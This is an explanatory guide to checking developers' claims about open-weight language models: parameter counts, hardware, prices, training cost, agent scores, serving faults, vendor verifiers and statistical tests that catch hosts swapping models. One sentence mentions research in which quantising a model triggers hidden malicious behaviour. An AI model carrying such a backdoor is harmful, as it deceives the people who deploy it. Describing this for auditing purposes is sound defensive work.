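# How to verify efficiency and agent-ability claims for open-weight language models

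## What developers claim and what outsiders can check

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that the developer adjusted during training until the predictions were good. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, a connection that lets other people's software send requests and receive answers. Others release open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes this from open source, which means publishing the training data and code as well, so that others can study or repeat the work. Few large releases include all of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covered sixteen notable releases and found none that included the account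 of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

Developers who publish a model's weights usually claim that it needs little computing power to run and can carry out long tasks on its own. On launch day, the main evidence for both claims is often the developer's own blog post. Outsiders can download the weights and gather better evidence for some claims. Anyone can count the parameters in an afternoon, but measuring speed takes rented hardware and some skill. Nobody outside the company can audit what it spent on training without its records.

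### How an open-weight model runs

Models process text in tokens, which are chunks of a few characters, such as a short word or part of a longer one. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, estimates on its results page *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that a million tokens fill about 1,500 A4 pages. A model's context window is the most tokens it can take into account at once.

Most of the largest open-weight models are mixtures of experts. In these models, many layers contain small sub-networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 896 experts and uses 16 per token, plus two that are always on, according to a user's post on Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish their weights. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active parameters,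 meaning those that process any one token. Less than 4% of the model is therefore used for each token, but the rest must stay in memory because the router may pick any expert for the next one. Total parameters mostly determine how much memory a buyer needs, and active parameters mostly determine how much arithmetic each token requires.

A language model runs in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole input in parallel, which keeps the chips' arithmetic units busy. In decode, it produces output one token at a time and has to fetch parameters from memory again at each step, so memory speed usually limits how fast it runs. Some developers now design for the two phases separately. DeepSeek (2026), another Chinese developer, launched V4.1-Flash in September with 552 billion total parameters. Of these, 8 billion are active for input and 16 billion for output, so a single figure for active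 parameters would describe only one phase.

A model keeps a KV cache, a stored record of earlier tokens that it uses to produce each new one. The cache grows with the length of the text and takes up fast memory that the weights also need. DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash's cache needs a quarter of the fast memory and an eighth of the disk storage that the previous generation's did. When a customer sends the same instructions or files again, the host can reuse the stored record and charge less. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reports off-peak prices of $0.003 per million tokens of cached input and $0.15 per million of fresh input, a fifty-fold difference, with output at $0.60 per million.

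Quantisation means storing or computing the model's numbers with fewer bits. It saves memory and time but can lower quality. For Amazon's Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, TrustList's directory entry *Ergo launch* lists downloads of 2.22 terabytes at sixteen bits per number, 1.17 terabytes at eight and 626 gigabytes at four. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with four-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward, so a four-bit copy of that model need not be degraded. A host that reduces a sixteen-bit model to four bits after training may lower its quality, because the model was not trained at that precision.

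An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as a terminal or a web browser, and uses the results of each step to choose the next. The model cannot open a file or run a test without a harness, the program that gives it tools, passes back results and determines when the task ends. The same weights can do well in one harness and badly in another, and they usually do better with a larger token budget, the maximum number of tokens the model may use on one task. An agent score is hard to interpret unless the harness and token budget are reported with it.

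The last term is distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). A student can gain some of the teacher's ability for much less than the teacher cost to develop. If the student's developer reports only its own spending, the student looks cheaper to create than it was.

### The field in December 2026, and who needs the checks

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models on 3 December, about three months behind the best closed model. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and its weights came out on 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives it the same size as Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters with about 104 billion active. Amazon Ergo led the American open-weight models on the same index. Amazon released it on 1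 December as its first open-weight model, and EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights* (2026) lists 55 billion active parameters. DeepSeek calls V4.1-Flash the smallest model of a new family and has promised a larger V4.1-Pro. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, dates from August. V4.1-Flash has the permissive MIT licence, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo each have their developer's own licence, and GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review above a threshold of $10 billion.

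Eight of the ten models that handled the most tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, were open-weight in August 2026, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight, according to Mozilla. When Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,411 developers about their difficulties with open models, 27% named high infrastructure or computing costs, the most common answer, and 18% named difficulty in evaluating or comparing models. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to tooling rather than ability. Many buyers choose open-weight models to save money, as *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports of the firms that resell Amazon's services. A wrong claim about the hardware a model needs could wipe out that saving, and the buyer may find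 out only after paying for the chips.

Governments have started to write rules that depend on facts about particular models. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) describe a US Department of Homeland Security order that restricts DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. They add that nobody yet knows how the order applies to other companies' models that were fine-tuned from DeepSeek's or trained on their outputs. An agency buying an American model may therefore have to ask where its abilities came from. China's commerce ministry has proposed requiring approval before developers share frontier models abroad, though Brand and Lambert expect open-source technology to be approved automatically. Officials in either country would have to judge how capable a model is, and they would need better evidence than a launch post.

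### Five kinds of claim

Developers make five kinds of claims when they launch a model: compute per token, hardware needed, price, training cost and agent scores. Outsiders can check some of these much more thoroughly than others.

Claims about compute per token are the easiest to test because the design files come with the weights. Outsiders can check DeepSeek's figures of 8 and 16 billion active parameters by counting, and can check its comparison of cache sizes if the older model's files are also available. However, automatic counts can be misleading. The download page for Amazon's *Ergo* shows an automatic count of 598 billion parameters, while Amazon states 1.1 trillion. This is probably because the MXFP4 format puts two four-bit numbers into each byte and adds a one-byte scale for every 32 numbers, so a counter that treats each byte as one parameter gives too low a total. If about 1.07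 trillion parameters are in that format and the remaining 30 billion are at sixteen bits, the counter should show just under 600 billion and the file should take up about 627 gigabytes. The actual file is 626 gigabytes, which supports Amazon's total, and this check doesn't require the hardware to run the model.

File size alone is not enough to verify hardware claims. It sets a minimum for memory, since a machine with less than 626 gigabytes cannot hold even the smallest official version of Ergo, but it reveals little about speed. According to Millward, Amazon reports more than 400 output tokens per second on Bedrock, its cloud service for models, and 2,200 in a "Turbo" mode on its new Trainium3SR chip. Turbo mode is in limited preview, so most outsiders cannot test it, and having the weights does not help them do so. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026)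 quotes TechCrunch as finding it unclear how easily customers could run Ergo themselves at first, since Amazon had optimised it for its own chips.

Access to an API is not enough to check these claims either. Pipeshift's *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3*, a vendor's guide, warns that customers cannot use the hosted service to predict the throughput of their own cluster, meaning the tokens it processes per second per chip for all users together. Moonshot reports that on its own system more than 90% of the input in coding work comes from the cache, whereas a new installation starts with an empty cache and different traffic.

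The cache-hit rate matters just as much for price. SemiAnalysis lists Kimi K3 at $3.00 per million tokens of fresh input and $0.30 for cached input. A customer pays an average of $0.57 per million at a 90% hit rate and $1.65 at 50%, nearly three times as much. Hosts also sell different configurations under the same model name. ModelIndex.ai's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine providers two days after Ergo's release. InferenceNet charged $0.90 for input and $2.70 for output for a four-bit version. Amazon's own service charged $1.00 and $3.00, with no precision listed. Featherless charged the same as Amazon for a context window a quarter as long.

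Only the companies' accounts would show whether any of these prices covers the cost of serving. DeepSeek says its price cuts pass on savings from a better design, but an outsider cannot tell from the price list whether they are a subsidy instead. When unrelated hosts serve the same weights for less than the developer does, as InferenceNet does with Ergo, the developer's price is probably not far below cost, although a new host may itself be selling at a loss to gain market share.

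Training claims are the hardest to test. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* credits the model's gains to "substantially larger post-training compute" but gives no figure with the phrase. According to Vast.ai's *Kimi K3*, Moonshot claimed that Kimi K3 had about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of the older Kimi K2. Scaling efficiency is roughly how much ability a design gains for each unit of training compute. To test that number, someone would have to train both designs at several sizes on the same data, and only Moonshot has the data and the logs. Outsiders can tell how large a model is from the finished weights, but not how many tokens it trained on, how many runs failed or what the data cost.

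Outsiders can check some agent scores but not others. Anyone with enough money can re-run a public benchmark, a set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, but developers increasingly rely on private ones. Moonshot reports results on Kimi Code Bench, which it built, alongside public tests. Amazon (2026) does the same with FMR-Bench, a set of tasks from its own businesses, and argues that these are the most objective measure because it kept their data out of training. That is a fair point about contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data, but the results give buyers reason for caution. Among the open-weight models in Amazon's comparison, Ergo comes first on all three internal tests but on only one of the nine public ones, with Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead on the other eight. Kimi may have had more training on public benchmarks, or Amazon may have tuned Ergo,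 deliberately or not, for the kind of work Amazon does. Outsiders can't tell which without the tasks. To its credit, Amazon marks which results come from independently run leaderboards and which from its own runs.

| Kind of claim | What the weights and design files can test | What takes paid hardware or an API | What takes the developer's own records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per token | Total and active parameters; size of the KV cache per token | Whether a working system comes near the speed that the design implies | How the developer's own service groups requests and reuses caches |
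| Hardware needed | The least memory that holds the model at each precision | Speed, energy use and number of users on a named chip; an API shows only the speed that one user gets | Results on chips that outsiders cannot rent; size and load of the developer's clusters |
| Price | Licence terms, which decide who may compete to host the model | List prices, tokens used and the total bill for a set of tasks | Whether the price covers the cost of serving |
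| Training cost | Model size, one ingredient of an estimate | Very little, short of training a comparable model | Chip-hours, failed runs, number of training tokens, spending on data and on other models' outputs |
| Agent scores | Nothing until someone runs the model, though the file stays the same from one test to the next | Scores on public benchmarks with a known harness and token budget; scores on new tasks | Scores on internal benchmarks; unpublished settings; whether benchmark tasks were in the training data |

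Outsiders could check some claims about Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API before they had the weights. Moonshot began selling access on 23 October, twelve days before it published the weights, as Willison (2026) noted at the time in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. By then, Artificial Analysis had already run its own set of tests over the API. It measured 77 output tokens per second, an average cost of $2.11 per task, and 150 million output tokens for the whole set, against a median of 87 million for comparable models. Outsiders could not check the model's size, its precision or the hardware it needs until the weights were published. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, was right that "open-weight" described an intention until then, but went too far in writing that nobody outside the company could check its numbers.

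Another weakness of an API is that the company can change the model it serves, whereas a downloaded file does not change. On 14 September DeepSeek began sending all requests for its older V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash. It announced the switch in advance, but a tester who missed the notice would have measured the wrong model.

### Rewriting a launch claim

Most launch claims are too vague to be proved false. Amazon writes that on AI SWE, the software-engineering part of FMR-Bench, Ergo averages 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, which makes it "50% faster" than Kimi K3.1 Pro and about 10% cheaper. Kimi's figures are 21.7 minutes and $1.58. The arithmetic is correct, but "50% faster" means that Ergo gets through one and a half times as many tasks in the same time, so each task takes 34% less time.

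The source of the advantage is less clear. On Bedrock, Ergo produces output about five times as fast as Kimi did on Moonshot's API when Artificial Analysis measured it in October, yet Ergo finishes tasks only one and a half times as fast. Ergo may use more tokens per task. Much of the time may also go into running tests and other tools, which a faster model does not shorten, or Amazon may have timed Kimi on a faster service. The prices suggest that Ergo uses more tokens. Amazon charges half as much for Ergo as Moonshot does for Kimi for fresh input, 30% as much for output and 15% as much for cached input. If Amazon used those list prices, and both models had the same mix of input and output, Ergo's bill being only 11% lower implies that it used at least 1.8 times as many tokens as Kimi. The ranking could easily reverse for a buyer who pays a different price per token or runs the model on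 different chips.

A version that outsiders could test would read something like this:

> Amazon Ergo takes at most two-thirds as long per DeepSWE task as Kimi K3.1 Pro and costs at least 10% less. Ergo here means the four-bit MXFP4 weights that Amazon published on 1 December 2026, and K3.1 Pro means the weights that Moonshot AI published on 4 November 2026, with no further quantisation. Both models run on the same sixteen Nvidia B300 chips with the same version of vLLM, one task at a time. They use the same version of the mini-SWE-agent harness, with at most 256,000 input tokens at any step and 500,000 output tokens per task. Time and cost are averages over three attempts at every task, and cost is based on each developer's list prices on 5 December 2026.

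DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark on which Amazon also reports results, replaces AI SWE here because Amazon keeps the AI SWE tasks private. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running models, and mini-SWE-agent is a small open-source harness. Running both models on the same chips removes any advantage Ergo gets from Amazon's own hardware, which makes the comparison relevant to a customer with an ordinary server. Someone who plans to buy access through Bedrock should compare the two commercial services instead. The tester can also choose the limits on input and output, but should set them before the first run and apply them to both models.

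Because this test uses DeepSWE instead of Amazon's own tasks, a pass would not confirm the 14.3-minute figure, and a failure would not disprove Amazon's claim about those tasks. The test can show whether Ergo's advantage carries over to work that Amazon did not choose, which matters more to most buyers than the original figure.

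## Confirming that the model under test is the released model

A tester who gets a poor score needs to know whether the model or the serving stack is at fault. The serving stack is the software and settings that run the model and answer requests. The choice of software alone can change a score substantially. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open-weight models on five popular serving programs and a reference program. They kept the weights, prompts, precision and chip the same and always took the most probable next token. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, one model scored 78.5% on the reference program and 61.9% on Ollama, which many people use to run models on their own machines.

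That was the largest gap among twenty model-benchmark pairs. The median gap between the best and worst program was about 3 points. The models had only 4 to 30 billion parameters, so these figures may not apply to a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Still, 3 points exceeds many of the differences developers advertise. For example, Moonshot AI's launch post puts K3.1 Pro 0.7 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0.

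A tester can rule out most serving faults in five steps: record the exact files, use the developer's settings, reproduce one published score from a benchmark that involves no agent, test tool calls, and compare hosts.

### Why the same weights give different results

A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving software draws one of them. Temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens, and top-p excludes the least likely ones. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, misuse of such settings caused a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported for the company's model K2 Thinking. Moonshot's API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when that model reasons before answering. The right values can also depend on the task. For Kimi K3, Moonshot used a top-p of 0.95 on single-step tests and 1.0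 on agent tests.

Two other faults come from translating between a conversation and plain text. A chat template turns the conversation into one string in the format used to train the model, with markers that show who is speaking. If a marker is missing, the model may not generate a reply. A parser then reads the model's output and turns any request for a tool into a real call. A parser that is too strict discards valid requests, which the benchmark then counts as failures by the model.

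Some models also need the harness to send back their earlier reasoning along with their answers. Kimi K3 writes out its reasoning before each answer, and Moonshot trained it to receive that text in later turns. The model card, reproduced in VESSL's *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*, has an example that can also serve as a test. The model picks five numbers in its reasoning and tells the user three, and the user then asks for the other two. If the stack has dropped the reasoning, the model can only guess.

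Quantisation changes the model's weights. Bugs in the KV cache corrupt the model's record of earlier tokens, and the damage may show only in long outputs.

Even correct installations of the same model will not match word for word. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. That difference can change one token, which may then change everything after it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to several API services and to their own copies of two models, always taking the most probable token. The outputs never matched exactly. Testers therefore have to compare scores, or patterns across many answers.

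### Recording the files and settings

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in its development. Developers sometimes release several under one name. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists both a preview of DeepSeek V4 Pro and a later checkpoint, labelled 0813, which adds a module to generate output faster. If a report gives only the name "DeepSeek V4 Pro", readers can't tell which one the tester used.

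A tester can confirm that the model's files match the released ones by comparing their hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. Hugging Face also gives each version of a model's folder a commit hash. The tester should record this as well as the hashes of the weight files, because the folder also contains the chat template and settings, which the developer can change without changing the weights.

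Quantised copies from third parties need particular care. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) studies quantised files that are in public registries but do not work at all. It also cites research in which quantising a model triggers hidden malicious behaviour. It's safest to test the developer's own files first and treat any quantised copy as a separate model.

A tester using an API has no model file to hash and can record only the host, the exact model name, the date, the advertised precision and the settings. Kimi K3.1 Pro has a standard version and a "Highspeed" version, which Moonshot describes as two to three times as fast. Willison found three reasoning levels on the API. A score from one combination of version and reasoning level may not hold for another.

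The next step is to set the model to the developer's recommended settings. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it followed DeepSeek's recommendations for context length, maximum output, temperature, top-p, retained reasoning, reasoning effort and the system prompt (the standing instruction placed before a conversation). Testers should add the name and version of the serving program to that list. Pape and colleagues surveyed more than 35,000 machine-learning papers and found that authors rarely report this information.

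### Reproducing one published score

CAISI ran the model on rented Nvidia H200 and B200 chips. To rule out errors in its setup, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. DeepSeek's figure was 90.1%, according to SemiAnalysis, and CAISI got 90%.

GPQA-Diamond suits this purpose because it needs no tools and a program can mark the answers. The tester has to match the sampling settings and the other settings listed by AISBench, an evaluation toolkit: the maximum output length, the prompt wording, the method of extracting answers, and the scoring formula. If the output limit is too low, for example, the model may run out of tokens before it answers, and the program will mark the question wrong.

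The match between 90.1% and 90% is good evidence against a serious fault, such as a broken template, but it can't rule out a small one. At a score of 90%, a single run of 198 questions has a standard error of up to 2 points, and DeepSeek's figure also has some error, so a real loss of a few points could go unnoticed. Repeated runs would reduce the uncertainty. The GPQA-Diamond check also did not cover tool calls, which CAISI's agent benchmark results depend on, and CAISI describes no separate test of them.

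If the score falls short of the published figure, the tester can run the same questions through the developer's API. If the API score reaches the published figure, the fault is probably in the tester's setup, and the tester can change one thing at a time, starting with the settings and the template. If the API score also falls short, either the published figure is in doubt or the developer has not disclosed something about how it ran the test.

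### What quantisation does to quality

Light quantisation often reduces quality too little for an ordinary benchmark to detect. Cai and colleagues compared five models with their eight-bit versions. The two largest, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, scored within a point of their eight-bit versions on three of the four benchmarks. On the fourth, GPQA-Diamond, the eight-bit versions scored higher, which is probably noise. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 lost more, falling from 65.4% to 61.6% on GSM8K and from 20.4% to 15.2% on a harder maths test.

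The evidence for Kimi K3 is similar. VESSL, a model-hosting company, converted most of its weights from MXFP4 to a coarser four-bit format, with one scaling factor for every 128 weights instead of every 32. VESSL then compared the converted model's scores with the published ones.

| Benchmark | VESSL's version | Published Kimi K3 | Difference | Two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 92.9 | 93.5 | −0.6 | 3.6 |
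| MMMU-Pro (images) | 80.3 | 81.6 | −1.3 | 1.9 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 82.0 | 74.7 | +7.3 | 7.7 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 56.9 | 58.7 | −1.8 | 5.8 |

All four differences are within two standard errors. VESSL warns that its test setup differed from the one used for the published scores. It also warns that the gain on AA-LCR should not count as an improvement, because another language model marked the answers and VESSL had not validated its marking. The other three scores fell slightly, which would fit a small real loss that the tests were too small to confirm. None of the four is an agent benchmark. An error rate too small to notice in single answers could matter more over the hundreds of steps an agent may take. A buyer who wants a quantised model for agent work should therefore test it on that work.

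### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot's Kimi Vendor Verifier, released alongside its model Kimi K2.6, is the most complete public tool for checking hosts. It has six checks, whereas Moonshot's earlier K2 Vendor Verifier tests only tool calls.

| Check | What it does | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-Verification | Sends requests with permitted and forbidden settings | A host that accepts the wrong temperature, top-p or similar setting |
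| OCRBench | Tests reading text in images for about five minutes | Image input that does not work |
| MMMU Pro | Asks questions about many kinds of images | Errors in how the host prepares images for the model |
| AIME2025 | Sets competition maths problems that need long answers | KV-cache bugs and damage from quantisation that short tests miss |
| K2VV ToolCall | Compares tool calls with those from Moonshot's API | Calls at the wrong time or in the wrong format |
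| SWE-Bench | Has an agent fix real software | Faults that build up over a long agent task |

Moonshot ran the six checks one after another in about 15 hours on two servers, each with eight Nvidia H20 chips, or roughly 240 chip-hours. Outsiders can run only five of them, because Moonshot has not published its SWE-Bench check. They can start with Pre-Verification, which takes the least compute and which Moonshot requires a host to pass before the benchmarks begin. The version in EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* consists of 55 tiny requests, most of which set one parameter to its default or to a wrong value. A correct Kimi host accepts every default and rejects every wrong value. Hosts of other developers' models will normally accept both, so this check does not work for them.

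The tool-call check sends 4,000 requests to a host and compares its decisions with those of Moonshot's API. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* counts a true positive when both call a tool, a false positive when only the host does, and a false negative when only Moonshot's API does. Precision is the share of the host's calls that match a call by Moonshot's API. Recall is the share of the API's calls that the host also made. The F1 score combines them:

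F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that, out of 100 requests, Moonshot's API calls a tool on 40, the host calls one on 45, and both call one on 36. Precision is then 36/45, or 80%, and recall is 36/40, or 90%, which gives an F1 of about 85%.

The model's choices are partly random, so a perfect score is not a realistic target. When Moonshot re-ran its own API and compared the results, F1 averaged 76% for K2 Thinking and 84% for K2-0905. Moonshot set the pass marks at 73% and 80%, respectively.

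The K2 Thinking mark is less demanding than it looks. Moonshot's API called a tool on 1,958 of the 4,000 requests, so a host that called one every time would have 49% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 66%. In November 2025, the host Chutes called tools 3,657 times and still scored 68.1%. Testers should look at the number of calls alongside F1.

F1 also doesn't measure which tool the model called or the arguments it passed, so Moonshot also reports schema accuracy, the share of calls that follow the required format. A provider can score well on one measure and poorly on the other. For K2-0905, Groq had perfect schema accuracy but failed on F1 with 69.5%, while Together passed on F1 with a schema accuracy of only 72%.

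### How vLLM fixed Kimi K2's tool calls

In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes running K2-0905 through this test on vLLM. Moonshot's API had made 1,286 tool calls, all of them valid. The same model on vLLM made 248, of which 218 were valid. The engineer found three faults:

- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model carried on with the user's text instead. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only those template settings that the model's files explicitly declared, and Moonshot's files had not declared this one.
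- When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a list. The template expected plain text and copied the list's code into the prompt.
- Moonshot's format gives each tool call an ID that begins with "functions." The model sometimes left this out, often after seeing badly formed IDs earlier in the conversation, and vLLM's parser then discarded the whole call. Moonshot's own API corrects old IDs before the model sees them.

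After Moonshot updated the template files, the engineer reran the test. The model made 1,325 calls, and 1,007 were valid, more than four times as many as before. Precision was 82.0%, recall 85.2% and F1 83.6%, about what Moonshot's API scores when compared with itself. A tester who had run an agent benchmark before the repair would have concluded that K2-0905 was very bad at using tools, even though its weights were not the problem.

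That still left 318 invalid calls. In some of them, the model called tools that were not in the request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to the tools provided, and vLLM had no equivalent at the time. The official API's perfect record therefore comes partly from software that buyers do not get with the weights. When a developer reports agent scores from its own API, a buyer who downloads the model may need to build similar safeguards to match them.

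### Comparing hosts with statistical tests

Most developers offer no verifier, but anyone who can run the released weights can compare a host's answers with their own. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from both the API and a trusted copy. They then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which the two have the same token. If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources should match about as often as answers from the same source. The test statistic is:

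D = average match within the trusted copy + average match within the API − 2 × average match between them

To see how large D can get by chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times, recalculating D each time. If the real value is larger than about 95% of the shuffled ones, the test flags the API.

Gao and colleagues report a median power (the probability that a test detects a real difference) of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. In summer 2024 they tested 31 services from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Some differed as much as an entirely different model would have. Each audit cost at most a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test.

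A flagged host is not necessarily worse. The size of the difference was only moderately related to accuracy on a coding benchmark, and a host may have changed a setting for an honest reason. Tests can also miss small changes. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduces a test that ranks each API answer among about 100 from a local copy of the model. The paper reports that this test beat earlier methods in most comparisons, but that no method reliably detected eight-bit versions of two of the three models tested.

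Hosts can also use a cheaper model for only some requests. When an eight-bit version supplied 20% of the answers, Cai and colleagues found that the test from *Model Equality Testing* flagged the host about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of requests needed:

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

Here ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, q is the chance that one of the substitute's answers is recognisable, and δ is the acceptable risk of missing the substitution. A tester who accepts a 5% risk needs about 60 requests if the host diverts 10% of them and half of the substitute's answers are recognisable, or about 600 if only 5% of those answers are recognisable.

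The newest method is designed to separate cheating from ordinary differences between hosts. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a local copy of the advertised model to measure how surprising each answer is. It adjusts the temperature until the batch as a whole looks normal, then counts the answers that are still far too surprising. On 26 apparently honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When 10% of 200 requests went to a substitute model, the method's power (its chance of detecting the substitution) was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. The two older tests had no power in the settings where the paper compared them, once their thresholds allowed for the same variation among honest services.

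The method still often fails to detect some substitutions. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. When an outside host served that release, the method detected it 69% of the time on long answers, with 200 requests and 10% substitution. When the answers came from the developer's own platform, the detection rate never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests or 25% substitution. Services that used four-bit weights nearly always passed on short answers. An audit takes a few minutes of chip time and less than 16 cents in API fees, but the models in this study had only about 30 billion parameters. To audit Kimi K3.1 Pro, a tester would need enough hardware to run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

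Stronger checks need the host's help. Some hosts return the probabilities behind each token, which reveal small changes more clearly than text does. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes tests of overall patterns from checks in which the host and tester share the random seed used to draw tokens. Sharing the seed lets the tester compare individual token choices. Some Nvidia chips can also certify which software and weights they are running. In a test by Cai and colleagues, certification reduced a small model's total output by less than 3% under heavy load. Without such help, a dishonest host can recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model, so testers should include prompts from their own work.

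### What agreement with the developer can show

The Kimi Vendor Verifier checks whether a host's results match Moonshot's, not whether Moonshot's claims are true. If benchmark answers had leaked into Kimi's training data, every faithful host would reproduce the same inflated score. CAISI's GPQA-Diamond check has the same limitation. It confirmed that CAISI's setup was sound, but not that DeepSeek V4 Pro is as good at science as its score suggests.

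Moonshot also sells access in competition with the hosts it grades. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* presents the tool as a way to choose a provider and promotes the company's own API. That doesn't make the results wrong, and a host that disputes its grade can repeat much of the work because Moonshot has published the code and half of the test requests. But the verifier treats Moonshot's API as correct by definition, and the test doesn't show that the API runs the weights Moonshot released.

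This check matters most when a developer opens its API before it publishes the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 in July 2026 and again with K3.1 Pro in October. On K3.1 Pro's launch day, Willison quoted an overall score of 55 from Artificial Analysis. That score applies to the service Moonshot was running then. It probably applies to the downloadable model too, but only a test of the weights can confirm that.

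Anyone who tests an API early should save the prompts, full answers, settings and dates. Once the weights are out, the tester can rerun a few benchmarks on them with the same settings and compare the answers. For K3.1 Pro, the security tests should come first, because *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the weights. The API version may already have included that change, in which case the results should match. If they do not, and the tester's setup has passed the earlier checks, the tester should label the October scores "Moonshot's API" rather than use the name of the open-weight model.

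## Calculating computing needs from the published design

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which looks up information from earlier tokens, and a second part that contains the experts. Every open-weight release includes a configuration file, a short text file that lists the number of layers, the number and size of the experts, and the dimensions of the attention part. Anyone can use these numbers to calculate, without renting hardware, how much memory a model needs and the fastest speed a given machine could reach.

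DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives enough detail to calculate the total and active parameter counts of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model has 61 layers, each with 384 experts to choose from and one that is always on. Each expert consists of three tables of 7,168 by 3,072 numbers, or 66 million parameters. Multiplying by 385 experts and 61 layers gives 1.55 trillion, and the attention parts bring the total to about 1.57 trillion, which DeepSeek rounds to 1.6 trillion. For each token, the router picks six experts per layer. Together with the always-on experts, these have 28 billion parameters. The attention parts add about 19 billion and the output layer about 1 billion, which brings the active count to within 1 billion of the 49 billion that DeepSeek states.

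This count is worth doing because secondary sources can get it wrong. GMI Cloud, which rents out AI chips, puts Kimi K3's active parameters at roughly 50 billion, about half the figure on Moonshot's model card. A buyer who used GMI Cloud's figure would overestimate the model's top speed by a factor of about two.

### The four formulas

**Weight memory = total parameters × bytes per parameter**

A parameter takes two bytes at 16 bits, one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. In MXFP4, a 4-bit format, the scaling factors add about 6%.

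**Operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters + attention operations**

The formula counts two operations for each active parameter because the model multiplies the parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. Some sources leave out this factor of two. *token economics* (2026), a set of lecture notes, divides active parameters by the chip's speed, so its times are half as long as this formula gives. The attention term depends on the model's design and grows with the length of the text.

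**KV cache = tokens × layers × numbers stored per token in each layer × bytes per number**

In ordinary attention, each layer caches two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. The key determines how relevant the token is to each later token, and the value holds the information that later tokens retrieve. Many recent models store a compressed version of both. Zhipu's technical report *GLM-5* (2026) compares a compressed cache of 576 numbers per token in each layer with a common uncompressed design that needs 2,048. Over GLM-5's 80 layers, at sixteen bits per number, the compressed version takes 92 kilobytes per token. A text of about 200,000 tokens, the longest GLM-5 trained on, needs 19 gigabytes of cache instead of 66. GLM-5 also stores a small index for choosing which tokens to read, which adds a little to the 19 gigabytes.

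**Single-user speed ceiling = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token**

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the chips can read from their memory each second. To produce a token, they must read every active parameter once, plus the part of the KV cache that the attention layers use. For short texts, the cache is small enough to ignore. This formula applies to one user at a time. With many users at once, different tokens use different experts and the chips read nearly the whole model, so *token economics* uses total parameters instead.

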